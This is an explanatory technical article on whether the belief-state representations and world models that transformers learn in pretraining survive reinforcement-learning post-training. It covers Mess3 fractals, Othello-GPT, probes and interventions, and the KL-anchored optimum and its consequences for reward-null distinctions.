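# Whether belief-state geometry and world models in transformers survive reinforcement-learning post-training

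## Belief states, world models, and what it would mean for them to survive

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Developers first train it to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The network receives a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a problem-solver. Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scored answers more likely.

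Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found that pretraining alone can give a transformer a running estimate of the hidden state that produced its training text. In networks trained on lists of board-game moves, they could read off the position of the board. In networks trained on the output of simple random processes, they could read off the exact probabilities that an ideal statistician would assign to the unseen state of the process. These estimates make sense as by-products of prediction, because knowing the hidden state improves prediction. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, and a good score may need only part of the estimate or none of it, which raises the question of what happens to the rest.

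### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model moves among unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible token at each step. The standard example in this field is Mess3, which Marzen and Crutchfield studied in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017). Mess3 has three states, 1, 2 and 3, and three matching tokens, A, B and C. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes it with two parameters, x and α. The process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and emits the token that matches the state it has just entered with probability α. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) gives the usual settings as α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. With these settings, the process stays in the same state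 with probability 0.9 at each step, and emits each of the two non-matching tokens with probability 0.075.

Suppose an observer knows these probabilities but sees only the letters. Before any letter arrives, each state has probability one third. Then A arrives. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85 and the other two with probability 0.075, so by Bayes' rule the observer's probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Next comes B. The process may have moved in the meantime, so the observer first spreads the probabilities out: state 1 gets 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and the other two get 0.11375 each. Then the observer multiplies each figure by the chance that the state in question emits B, which gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085, and divides by their sum, 0.1632, so that the three add up to one again. The result is 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. (The sum has a meaning of its own: it is the probability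 the observer had assigned to B before seeing it.)

That triple of numbers is a belief state, the correct probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far. The whole update fits on one line. Write the belief as a row of numbers η, and let T(x) be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting token x and moving to state j from state i. Then

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**),

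where **1** is a column of ones and the division rescales the result to sum to one. The same arithmetic, carried on for a few short histories, gives these values.

| Tokens so far | Belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Probability of A, B, C next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.674, 0.163, 0.163 |
| A A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.756, 0.122, 0.122 |
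| A B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.348, 0.504, 0.148 |
| B A | 0.593, 0.355, 0.052 | 0.504, 0.348, 0.148 |

Order matters, as the last two rows show. A count of letters is not enough to predict Mess3 well.

Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for complete ignorance. The set of all distributions over a finite set of states is called a simplex, and for three states it is this triangle. Plotting the belief state of every possible history gives a shape called the belief-state geometry of the process.

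For Mess3 the shape is a fractal because each token acts as a function that maps the whole triangle to a smaller one near one of its corners. The function for A gives a triangle near the first corner, with its own corners at about (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.37, 0.59, 0.03) and (0.37, 0.03, 0.59). The functions for B and C do the same near the other two corners. After one token, every belief lies in one of three shrunken copies of the triangle, after two tokens in one of nine smaller copies, and so on without end. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, identify this as an iterated function system, the construction that also generates many textbook fractals, except that here the chance of applying each function depends on where the current point lies. Because the functions pull points together, the beliefs settle onto one fixed set wherever they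 started. That set is generally infinite even when the process has few hidden states, and predicting Mess3 perfectly requires infinitely many distinct beliefs even though three hidden states are enough to generate it.

### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used this mathematics to predict what the inside of a trained transformer should look like. They trained a small four-layer transformer on Mess3 strings of up to ten tokens. It received only the letters, not the states or beliefs. At each position in the string, a transformer carries a vector of activations, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Here the vector had 64 entries. For each possible input, they recorded that vector, a, and calculated the correct belief, b, from the formula above. They then used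 ordinary linear regression to find the matrix W and the offset c that made Wa + c as close as possible to b.

When they plotted Wa + c for all inputs, the fractal appeared. The map has only 195 adjustable numbers, while Mess3 has 59,049 different strings of length ten, so the regression had little capacity to produce the fractal by itself. Two controls support this. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target shape but made the pairing wrong, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle. When they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and plotted the rest, the fractal still appeared. The fractal was blurred early in training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved.

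Simplex, the research organisation where two of the authors work, stresses that this shape comes from updating beliefs about the three-state generator, and that neither the generator nor the strings have it. The updating is more complicated than the generator itself.

Later work has replicated the finding. Piotrowski and colleagues traced how a one-layer network constructs the belief-state geometry. Its attention mechanism, which lets each position draw on earlier ones, adds up a separate contribution from every earlier token, with weights that shrink with distance. This sum cannot reproduce Bayes' rule exactly and produces a different fractal, which the rest of the layer then transforms into nearly the right one. Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 networks for ten times as long as the original and found that the error of the linear map kept falling. In a single run ten times longer again, the error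 began to rise and then started to level off. A finite network seems to settle on something close to the Bayesian belief but slightly different from it, so a fair test of post-training compares the result with the base model's own imperfect estimate rather than with the exact Bayesian belief.

The 2024 paper states the limits of its result. The processes it studied had three to five states and two or three tokens. The experiments showed that the belief was present but did not test whether the network used it. Good prediction also does not strictly require a linear layout, since an earlier hand-built transformer solves one of the same tasks perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

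### Why a predictor keeps what the next token hides

In Mess3, the probability of each letter coming next is always 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the matching state, so the set of beliefs and the set of next-token predictions have the same shape. The fractal found in a network might therefore be little more than a copy of the network's output. Showing that a network holds a belief state requires two histories with the same correct prediction for the next token but different correct predictions for later tokens.

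Two histories can give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for the token after it. This happens in a process that Shai and colleagues call Zero-One-Random, which repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose an observer who starts at an unknown point sees 1, 0. Either the 0 was the random bit, or the 1 was the random bit and the 0 began a new round. These are equally likely, so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who sees 0, 1 makes the same forecast for a different reason: those tokens must be the fixed pair, so the random bit comes next. If the next token is 0 in both cases, the first observer knows that a 1 follows, and the second knows that a 0 follows. A predictor that had merged the two histories because their next-token forecasts matched could not tell which of these comes next.

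Training on the next token rewards knowledge of later tokens because a distinction between pasts that doesn't affect the current prediction may affect a later one, and the training loss counts both. Marzen and Crutchfield describe the minimum a perfect predictor must store, which is enough to tell two pasts apart unless they give the same probabilities for the entire future. The argument is a proof for a recurrent network, which carries one state forward and has no further access to earlier tokens. It isn't a proof for a transformer, which can attend to the whole input at every step and so could in principle discard a distinction at one position and recompute it at the next, but experiments have found that transformers keep the distinction anyway.

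Shai's team trained a network on a process that emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 exactly when the two differ. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast. After training, the distances between beliefs in the network matched the distances between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match). The distances between next-token forecasts matched them poorly (R² = 0.31). The researchers could recover the belief geometry only by combining the activations of all layers, not from any single layer. By the last layer, the network has only the next token left to predict and can discard other information. A researcher who examines only that layer could therefore mistakenly attribute to post-training a loss that was already present in the base model.

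### The board inside Othello-GPT

Work on games reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as F4 or D6, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization cannot explain this, because a network trained with one of the four possible opening moves excluded still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on a test set that included games with that opening.

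The team then trained small classifiers to predict the content of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear classifiers were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Classifiers with one extra layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% when applied to an untrained network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With those labels, a linear classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

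A board position is a belief state with no uncertainty, because the moves so far determine the board, and the board and the player to move determine which continuations are possible. Shai and colleagues use this to connect the Othello result with their own. They add that the full simplex for a board game would have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold it only in compressed form. The term "world model" usually refers to the kind of representation found in the Othello work, in which a network represents the state of whatever its text describes.

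The Othello work was persuasive because it tested whether the network uses its board representation. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered the activations partway through a computation until their classifier reported one disc as flipped, then let the computation finish. The predicted moves fitted the altered board, whereas they would still have fitted the real one if the network did not use the representation. Measured against the legal moves of the altered board, the network made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 when the researchers changed nothing. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda's team got equally good results by just adding a vector to the activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the account that grew out of this work as two steps, in which the network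 updates the board and then derives the legal moves from it. Researchers still dispute how much of the classifiers' accuracy is evidence about the network, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retests the claim with a changed method.

### Probes and interventions

Both lines of research use the same two instruments. One is the probe, a simple map fitted from a network's activations to a quantity the researcher already knows. A linear probe uses a linear map, as did the regression that recovered the Mess3 fractal. A probe that works on new data shows that the information is present in the activations in an accessible form. But probing is correlational, as Nanda and colleagues put it, and the network may carry information that has no effect on its output.

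The other method is intervention, in which a researcher changes the activations and observes how the output changes. Editing the Othello board is one example. An interchange intervention is cleaner because it needs no invented activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces part of the activations in one run with the same part from the other, and measures how far the output shifts towards the other run's output. The output shifts if the replaced component carries the board or the belief and the output depends on it. If there is no shift, the network wasn't using that component, at least for this decision.

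Post-training may preserve information but change the directions in which the network stores it. A probe fitted on the base model and applied unchanged to the post-trained model will then fail, just as it would if the information had been lost. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore fit a new probe on every model they test in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, the first detailed study of what post-training does to belief states.

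### What post-training optimises

Post-training takes several forms, which affect a network differently. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on good answers written by people or another model.

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for its answers, without a reference answer to copy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to the same prompt from the model and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation to get each answer's advantage. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong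 ones less likely. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Two right answers with different wording get the same advantage, so the score doesn't favor either wording. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one, and doesn't sample new answers during training.

Many versions of reinforcement learning add an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the base model. The quantity to maximise is then

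expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π stands for the model in training and π_ref for the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are: it is the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the trained model gives an output and the probability that the base model gives it. It is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β sets the strength of the anchor. As Li, Zheng and colleagues recount, earlier recipes used values of 0.04 and 0.001, and most current ones set β to zero and so drop the anchor altogether.

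Even a β of 0.04 makes the penalty weak relative to the reward. For a single decision, one full point of reward then outweighs a divergence of up to 25 nats, which is enough to make the model always give an answer that the base model would have given once in seventy billion tries. The penalty matters mainly among answers that earn the same reward. There, the reward doesn't counteract it, so even a small β can preserve the base model's preferences, and there are theorems that quantify this protection exactly.

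### Four questions inside "survive"

To study what reward training does to a belief state, we need to know which parts of the belief affect the reward. Suppose a network trained on Mess3 is rewarded for telling whether the hidden state is state 1. The beliefs (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) then call for the same action and have the same expected reward, but the probability that the next token is B is 0.38 under one and 0.18 under the other. We call a difference between belief states a reward-null distinction if it doesn't change the expected reward of any action. This one is next-token-visible because it changes the prediction for the next token. In the Zero-One-Random process, the difference between the histories 1, 0 and 0, 1 changes only later predictions, so it would be a next-token-invisible distinction under any reward that ignored it. Pretraining gives a network an incentive to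 keep both kinds of distinction, but the reward provides no incentive to keep either.

Li, Zheng and colleagues define three possible outcomes for such a distinction, using three measurements that they compare with the base model. The first is whether the distinction is still represented, meaning that a linear probe can recover it. The second is whether the decision still depends on it. They test this by taking pairs of histories that agree on everything the reward depends on but differ in other ways, and measuring how much the output changes when they swap one for the other. The third is the distinction's share of the variance in the activations.

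| Fate | Can a probe recover it? | Does the decision depend on it? | Share of activation variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | much less than before | no longer matters | no longer matters |
| Rerouted | yes | much less than before | may or may not fall |
| Rescaled | yes | yes | falls |

The column on variance is the one most likely to mislead, because a model's activations can lose variance along a direction without losing information. Studies that compare models before and after post-training often report that activations have become compressed, meaning that fewer directions account for most of their variance. But if one shrinks the activations along some direction to a tenth of their size and multiplies the weights that receive them by ten, the network computes exactly the same outputs. The choice of probe can also make information seem lost when it is still present. Li, Zheng and colleagues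 took a set of beliefs embedded exactly in activation space and shrank one component to 3% of its size. An ordinary least-squares probe still recovered that component with an R² of 0.954, while a probe with the common penalty on large weights had an R² of only 0.139.

A fourth question, which none of these measurements settles, is whether the model's output is still a prediction of anything. A base model's output is a forecast. After the single letter A in Mess3, it should give A a probability of 0.67 and the other letters 0.16 each, and anyone can check those figures against how often each letter follows. Suppose the same network is then trained, without an anchor, on a reward of one point for naming the next letter. The best policy after that A is to name A every time, which scores 0.67 points on average, whereas naming letters in proportion to their probabilities scores 0.51. The output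 then gives A a probability of 1, which is badly wrong as a forecast because B or C follows in about a third of cases. Yet to choose the best letter across contexts, the network must still track something of the belief state. A belief can therefore survive by all three earlier measures in a model whose output is no longer a forecast.

Supervised fine-tuning does not raise this difficulty in the same form, because the fine-tuned model still predicts a source, which is whoever wrote the answers. One could similarly describe a model trained on reward as predicting an imaginary author who writes only answers that score well. That description is useful only if someone can specify the author without consulting the model, because any distribution over text perfectly predicts itself.

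## What the training objectives require a model to keep

Part of the question can be answered without experiments. Each training objective has an optimum, the output distribution that scores best on it, and we can work out which differences between belief states change that optimum. A network that reaches the optimum must have those differences available when it produces its output. Keeping other differences does not improve its score, though the network may keep them anyway.

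### The reward-null kernel

Li, Zheng and colleagues built processes in which they could compute the dispensable part of a belief exactly. Each hidden state pairs a task variable, c, with a nuisance variable, f. Occasionally a query token appears and the model picks an action, earning a reward of 1 if the action belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. The nuisance variable affects which tokens appear but has no effect on the reward.

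The model can't observe the hidden state, so the best it can do is weight the rewards by its belief. Write b for the belief as a column of probabilities and M for the table of rewards, with one row per action and one column per hidden state. The expected rewards of all the actions are then

q(b) = M b.

Two beliefs b and b′ give every action the same expected reward exactly when M(b − b′) = 0. The reward-null kernel is the set of vectors v for which Mv = 0 and whose entries sum to zero, as the entries of any difference between two probability distributions do. Anyone who knows the process and the reward can compute the kernel before training.

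Here the expected rewards depend only on the class marginal, which is the total belief in each value of c. The main process has three values of c and three of f, so a belief consists of nine probabilities with eight degrees of freedom. The class marginal accounts for two of these. The other six make up the kernel, so most of what a perfect predictor tracks does not affect the expected rewards.

Only some of these six dimensions affect the next-token forecast. Each token in the main process combines a task symbol with a nuisance symbol, which is 0 or 1. The first nuisance state emits 0 with probability 0.95, the second emits 1 with probability 0.95, and the third emits either with equal probability. Certainty about the first state and certainty about the second give very different forecasts, so the difference between them is next-token-visible. An observer who considers the first two states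 equally likely and one who is certain of the third both give 0 and 1 equal probability. But the nuisance variable stays in its state with probability 0.85, so after a 0 arrives, the first observer gives another 0 a probability of 0.81, while the second still gives it 0.5. The difference between their initial beliefs is next-token-invisible because it affects only later forecasts. If E is the table of emission probabilities, the invisible part of the kernel consists of the vectors d with dᵀE = 0. In the main process, the visible and invisible parts have three dimensions each, and the invisible part accounts for 11 to 12% of the variance of the belief states.

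### The anchored optimum

Take a single decision after a given history, so that π and π_ref are distributions over actions, and let q_a be the expected reward of action a. Writing out the divergence turns the anchored objective into one sum:

E_π[q] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β Σ_a π(a) log [ π_ref(a) exp(q_a/β) / π(a) ].

Now define

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(q_a/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this gives

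E_π[q] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the result this way. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics.

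Suppose a base model answers "what is 2 + 2?" with "4" 30% of the time, "four" 10% of the time and "5" otherwise, and both correct forms earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the probabilities of "4" and "four" by e², about 7.4, and rescales all three to 62%, 21% and 17%. At β = 0.04, the probability of "5" falls to nearly zero, and "4" and "four" rise to about 75% and 25%. "4" remains three times as likely as "four" in both cases.

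This holds in general, because taking logarithms of π\* gives

log [π\*(a)/π\*(a′)] = log [π_ref(a)/π_ref(a′)] + (q_a − q_a′)/β.

When two actions have the same expected reward, the last term is zero and their log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are the same as in the base model. When two histories have beliefs that differ only within the kernel, the last term is the same for both, so the optimum preserves any difference the base model had between them in the log-odds of any two actions. Li and colleagues call these two results together the anchor identity. The first result was already known, and their contribution is to work out its consequences for belief states.

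In the main design, every token is also an action, and the reward depends only on the token's task symbol. Each class therefore contains two tokens with equal reward. The base model's preference between them is part of its next-token forecast, which depends on the nuisance belief. The anchored optimum has to reproduce that preference, so it depends on the belief only through the class marginal and the next-token forecast. At every β above zero, a network at the optimum still needs the visible part of the kernel, but this decision doesn't require the invisible part.

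The protection comes from the base model's preferences, so it disappears where the base model has none. If the actions are new tokens to which the base model gives equal probability, the optimum does not depend on any part of the kernel. In the intermediate case, each class has only one action, so there are no ties and only the second half of the identity applies. The base model's differences in log-odds persist, but a strong reward pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1, where the same difference in log-odds barely changes them. The theory predicts that switching between two histories that differ only in their nuisance symbols changes the output probabilities by 0.154 at β = 1, 0.070 at β = 0.3 and 0.008 at β = 0.04.

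GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group, which changes the effective size of the reward but leaves equally rewarded outputs tied. The anchor departs further from the theory. Training code can't sum over all possible texts, so it estimates the divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) analyses the usual estimators. An estimator can be right on average and still have the wrong gradient, because automatic differentiation ignores how the weights affect which outputs the model samples. The estimator that GRPO made popular is placed directly in the training loss and has this defect. With a simpler estimator in the same place, the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty provides no anchor at any β.

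For a single decision, the average gradient of the GRPO version is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with its arguments exchanged, and the optimum becomes π(a) = β π_ref(a)/(λ − q_a), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded actions still keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model. The second half of the identity fails, because λ can vary between histories that have the same expected rewards. The optimum also leaves much more probability on errors. In the arithmetic example at β = 0.04, "5" keeps a probability of 2.4%, compared with less than one in ten billion under the intended objective. Li and colleagues computed the divergence exactly in their GRPO runs on small networks, so those runs test the intended objective and not this common variant.

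### Objectives without an anchor

Supervised fine-tuning copies whatever the author of the labels does. Suppose a demonstrator knows the true class and picks among the correct tokens in a way that has nothing to do with the nuisance variable. A model that predicts this demonstrator perfectly gives action a the probability

Σ_k (belief in class k) × (probability that the demonstrator picks a when the class is k).

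The supervised optimum depends only on the class marginal, not on the base model's preferences, so the model can discard the whole kernel at the decision. The kernel would be needed again if the demonstrator's choice among equally good answers followed the nuisance variable. With an anchor, the base model's preferences determine that choice instead. If the demonstrator always uses one standard token per class, the supervised optimum lies 19 to 33 times farther from the base model, measured by KL, than an anchored optimum with the same reward.

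DPO is one of the anchored objectives, even though it trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. If the judge's chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference in reward according to the Bradley–Terry model, DPO has the same optimum, π\*.

Reward without an anchor leaves the choice open. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the result as distribution collapse. If one text has the highest reward, the optimal model produces only that text, and neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward function changes this. If several texts tie for the highest reward, the optimum puts all its probability on them, but any division among them is equally good. The objective therefore allows a model to lose its base preferences without requiring it to. (A theorem that agents capable of reaching many different goals must contain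 a world model does not help here, because it concerns broad competence and not a single narrow reward.)

An objective can prevent collapse without preserving the base model's distinctions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, and says the anchor only counteracts that pressure. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that the trained model produces outcomes in proportion to their reward. This keeps outputs varied, but without an anchor it makes equally rewarded outcomes equally likely, regardless of their probabilities under the base model, and the optimum no longer depends on the kernel.

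| Objective | What the optimal output depends on | Next-token-visible part | Next-token-invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token pretraining, over all later tokens | the whole belief | needed | needed |
| Anchored reward, base model has preferences among ties | class marginal and next-token forecast | needed | free |
| Anchored reward, base model has no preferences | class marginal | free | free |
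| Supervised labels unrelated to the nuisance variable | class marginal | free | free |
| Reward without an anchor | which class is best | free | free |

Except for the first, the rows describe a single decision, and "free" means only that the decision can do without the distinction.

### Updating the part that matters

A model may later need a distinction that doesn't affect its current decision. Li and colleagues show this with a small example. Let c and f each be 0 or 1, and let the token be their exclusive-or, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The reward depends only on c. One observer is certain that f is 0, another is certain that f is 1, and both consider the two values of c equally likely. Their expected rewards are identical, so the difference between their beliefs lies in the kernel. When the token 0 arrives, the first observer concludes that c is 0, and the second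 concludes that c is 1. An observer who had kept only the belief about c would still consider both values equally likely.

To capture this, the paper defines a stricter equivalence. Two beliefs are equivalent only if they give the same expected rewards now and after every possible sequence of further tokens. This is the coarsest grouping of beliefs that still determines the expected rewards and can be updated using only the current group and the next token, a property called filter closure. In the main process, where the two variables evolve independently and emit separate symbols, two beliefs are equivalent whenever they give the same expected rewards now. In a second process, called entangled, one symbol depends on the sum of the two variables. In that process, swapping the nuisance parts of two beliefs and then observing one more token changes the reward-relevant belief by 0.14 on average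 and changes which class is best in 17% of cases.

Like the argument about next-token prediction, this argument is a proof only for recurrent networks, which must keep certain reward-null distinctions in their state. A transformer can recompute the belief from earlier tokens, so the exclusive-or example shows only that it must use those distinctions somewhere in the computation leading to the decision.

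### Why variance cannot show a loss

The earlier example, which shrinks the activations along one direction and enlarges the weights that receive them, is one case of a general theorem. Li and colleagues prove that no measurement of how variance spreads over directions can establish that information has disappeared. Let x be the activations at some layer and g the rest of the network, so that the output is g(x). For any invertible matrix G, replacing x with Gx and applying G⁻¹ before g leaves the output unchanged, because g(G⁻¹Gx) = g(x).

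The other two measurements don't change either. If a linear probe f works on x, then f applied after G⁻¹ makes identical predictions from Gx. An interchange intervention on a subspace has a counterpart on the image of that subspace that produces the same change in output. But the covariance of the activations changes from Σ to GΣGᵀ, which can equal any covariance matrix of the same rank. If Σ = LLᵀ and the desired covariance is L′L′ᵀ, we can choose G so that GL = L′. Variance can therefore be redistributed across directions without changing anything the network represents or uses.

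The penalised probe described earlier missed a shrunken component that an ordinary probe could still read. At 3% of its original size, the component requires weights 33 times larger, and the penalty discourages large weights. For a single component with variance v and a penalty of strength p, the fitted weight is v/(v + p) of its value without the penalty. If p is 1% of v, the effect is negligible, with an R² of 0.9999. Shrinking the component to 3% of its size multiplies v by 0.0009, and with the same penalty the R² drops to 0.16.

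Anchored training should produce this kind of compression even when it reaches its optimum. There, equally rewarded tokens keep their differences in log-probability while the gap between good and bad classes grows as 1/β, so the kernel accounts for a smaller share of the output's variance as β falls. In the main process, that share is 0.30 in the base model, 0.003 at β = 0.04 and 0.000002 at β = 0.001, although the log-odds within each class are the same in all three.

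Real networks have less freedom than the theorem allows, because their normalisation layers permit only rotations as exact symmetries. The distribution of variance is therefore a real property of a trained network and worth measuring, but it is not a measure of information. Activations that look less compressed haven't necessarily kept more information, since deleting a direction can also make them look that way. If three directions have variances of 98, 1 and 1, removing the first leaves two with equal variance.

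### From one decision to whole texts

In the cases so far, the model makes one decision and never reads its own action back as input. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. A language model solving a mathematics problem makes hundreds of decisions, takes each one as input to the next, and usually receives one score at the end. The optimal distribution over whole texts is still proportional to π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β), but we can't tell from this formula alone what a model must track as it writes.

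Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the token-by-token version in *Q♯* and attribute it to earlier work. The optimal probability of a token is the base model's probability times the average of exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here R is the reward still to come, and the average is over the base model's continuations after that token. They use this formula to steer a frozen base model with a learned estimate of the average. Combining the formula with a hidden Markov model shows what happens to the belief state.

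Suppose the base model predicts such a process perfectly and the reward is a sum of fixed amounts ρ(x), one for each token x. Let w(x) = exp(ρ(x)/β). The base model's probability of a text is the initial belief η₀ multiplied by the tables T(x) from the update rule, one per token, so the optimum is

π\*(x₁ … xₙ) ∝ η₀ [w(x₁)T(x₁)] [w(x₂)T(x₂)] … [w(xₙ)T(xₙ)] **1**.

The belief partway through is the product up to that point, rescaled to sum to one. Each w(x) is a single number, so it multiplies every entry of that row equally, and the rescaling cancels it. The old belief b, updated by the old rule, is therefore still enough, together with the number of tokens left, to determine everything the optimal model will do.

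What changes is the way the belief determines the output. For each hidden state s, let h(s) be the average of exp(R/β) over the continuations that the original process would produce from s. Under the optimum, the probability of being in state s given the tokens so far is

b(s) h(s) / Σ b(s′) h(s′),

with the sum running over all states s′. The old belief tilts towards states with good prospects. Consider two states, of which the first emits A with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. The reward is 1 for A, β is 1, and one token remains. Then h is 0.9e + 0.1 = 2.55 for the first state and 0.2e + 0.8 = 1.34 for the second. A belief of (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.65, 0.35), and the probability of A rises from 0.55 to 0.77.

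The effect is stronger when more tokens remain. In Mess3 with the usual settings, the same reward for A and the same β, h for state 1 is about 9.4 times h for either other state when many tokens remain. The centre of the triangle, which represents complete ignorance, then moves to (0.82, 0.09, 0.09). The optimal probability of A as the first token is 0.87, compared with 0.58 if only the reward for that token counted. The difference comes from continuations, since an A now makes further As more likely.

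Multiplying by h and rescaling moves the fractal towards one corner of the triangle. This keeps the corners in place and straight lines straight, and dividing by h and rescaling undoes it, so no information is lost. But the map isn't linear, so if a network's activations changed from a linear image of b to a linear image of the tilted belief, a linear probe for b would fit less well. An experimenter who tested only for b could mistake this for damage. Tests on generated sequences therefore need probes for both b and the tilted belief.

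Distinctions between histories that don't affect the next-token prediction also matter again when whole texts are considered. For two histories with the same number of tokens left, the optimum multiplies the base model's probability of each continuation by a positive factor that is the same for both histories, then rescales. If the resulting probabilities match for every continuation, the base model's probabilities must have matched too. So at any β above zero, two histories that pretraining rewarded the model for distinguishing over the remaining tokens still differ under the optimum. At small β the difference may be tiny in practice, because low-reward continuations become so rare that distinctions affecting only them hardly matter.

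Published work already contains the components of this argument. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) fit a hidden Markov model to a language model and steer the language model towards an attribute such as non-toxicity, which they score as a product of one weight per token. As in the argument here, the weights of past tokens factor out, and a single backward pass computes the expected future weight for each hidden state. They also find that real attributes depart from the product form to varying degrees. In earlier work on the physics of rare events, *Extreme Quantum Advantage for Rare-Event Sampling*, Aghamohammadi, Loomis and colleagues (2017) reweight a hidden Markov process so that unusual sequences become typical. The reweighted process has the same states and possible transitions, and only the probabilities change. The application to belief states after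 reward training is only a derivation. No published study appears to have trained a network on anchored sequence rewards and checked whether it represents b, the tilted belief or both.

### Rewards that depend on the whole text

Many rewards are not sums over tokens. Suppose that, in the two-state process above, a finished text earns a reward of 1 if it contains an even number of As. With one token left and a belief of (0.5, 0.5), the optimal probability of A is 0.77 if the count so far is odd and 0.31 if it is even. The belief is the same in both cases, so it is no longer sufficient, and the model also has to track whether the count is odd.

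A finite checker is a program with a fixed number of internal states that reads a text token by token and accepts or rejects it at the end. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) study constraints that such a checker can test, such as requiring the phrase "gets cold" to appear somewhere, which takes three checker states. They show that the chance of eventual acceptance depends on both the hidden state and the checker's state, and they compute it for every pair of the two by working backwards from the end of the text. The same recursion gives h for a reward. The combined system has one state per pair, which is an instance of the general rule for composing processes in *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025).

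This adds less for the model to track than the number of pairs suggests, because the tokens already written determine the checker's state. The model needs b plus one discrete variable, and the tilt now depends on that variable. A checker with two states would produce two fractals, each with its own distortion, instead of the single distorted fractal that training on a sum of token rewards would produce.

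The restriction to finite checkers matters because a program that verifies matching brackets needs a stack, a list of the brackets still open, which can grow as long as the text. In *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the probability of success depends on the contents of that stack as well as on the checker's state and the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues point out that a length limit always makes some finite checker possible, but that checker may be enormous. For mathematics problems, the checker can be simple. The reward that Shah and colleagues describe compares the answer in a marked box with the correct one. The difficult quantity is h, the chance that a half-written solution will lead to the right answer.

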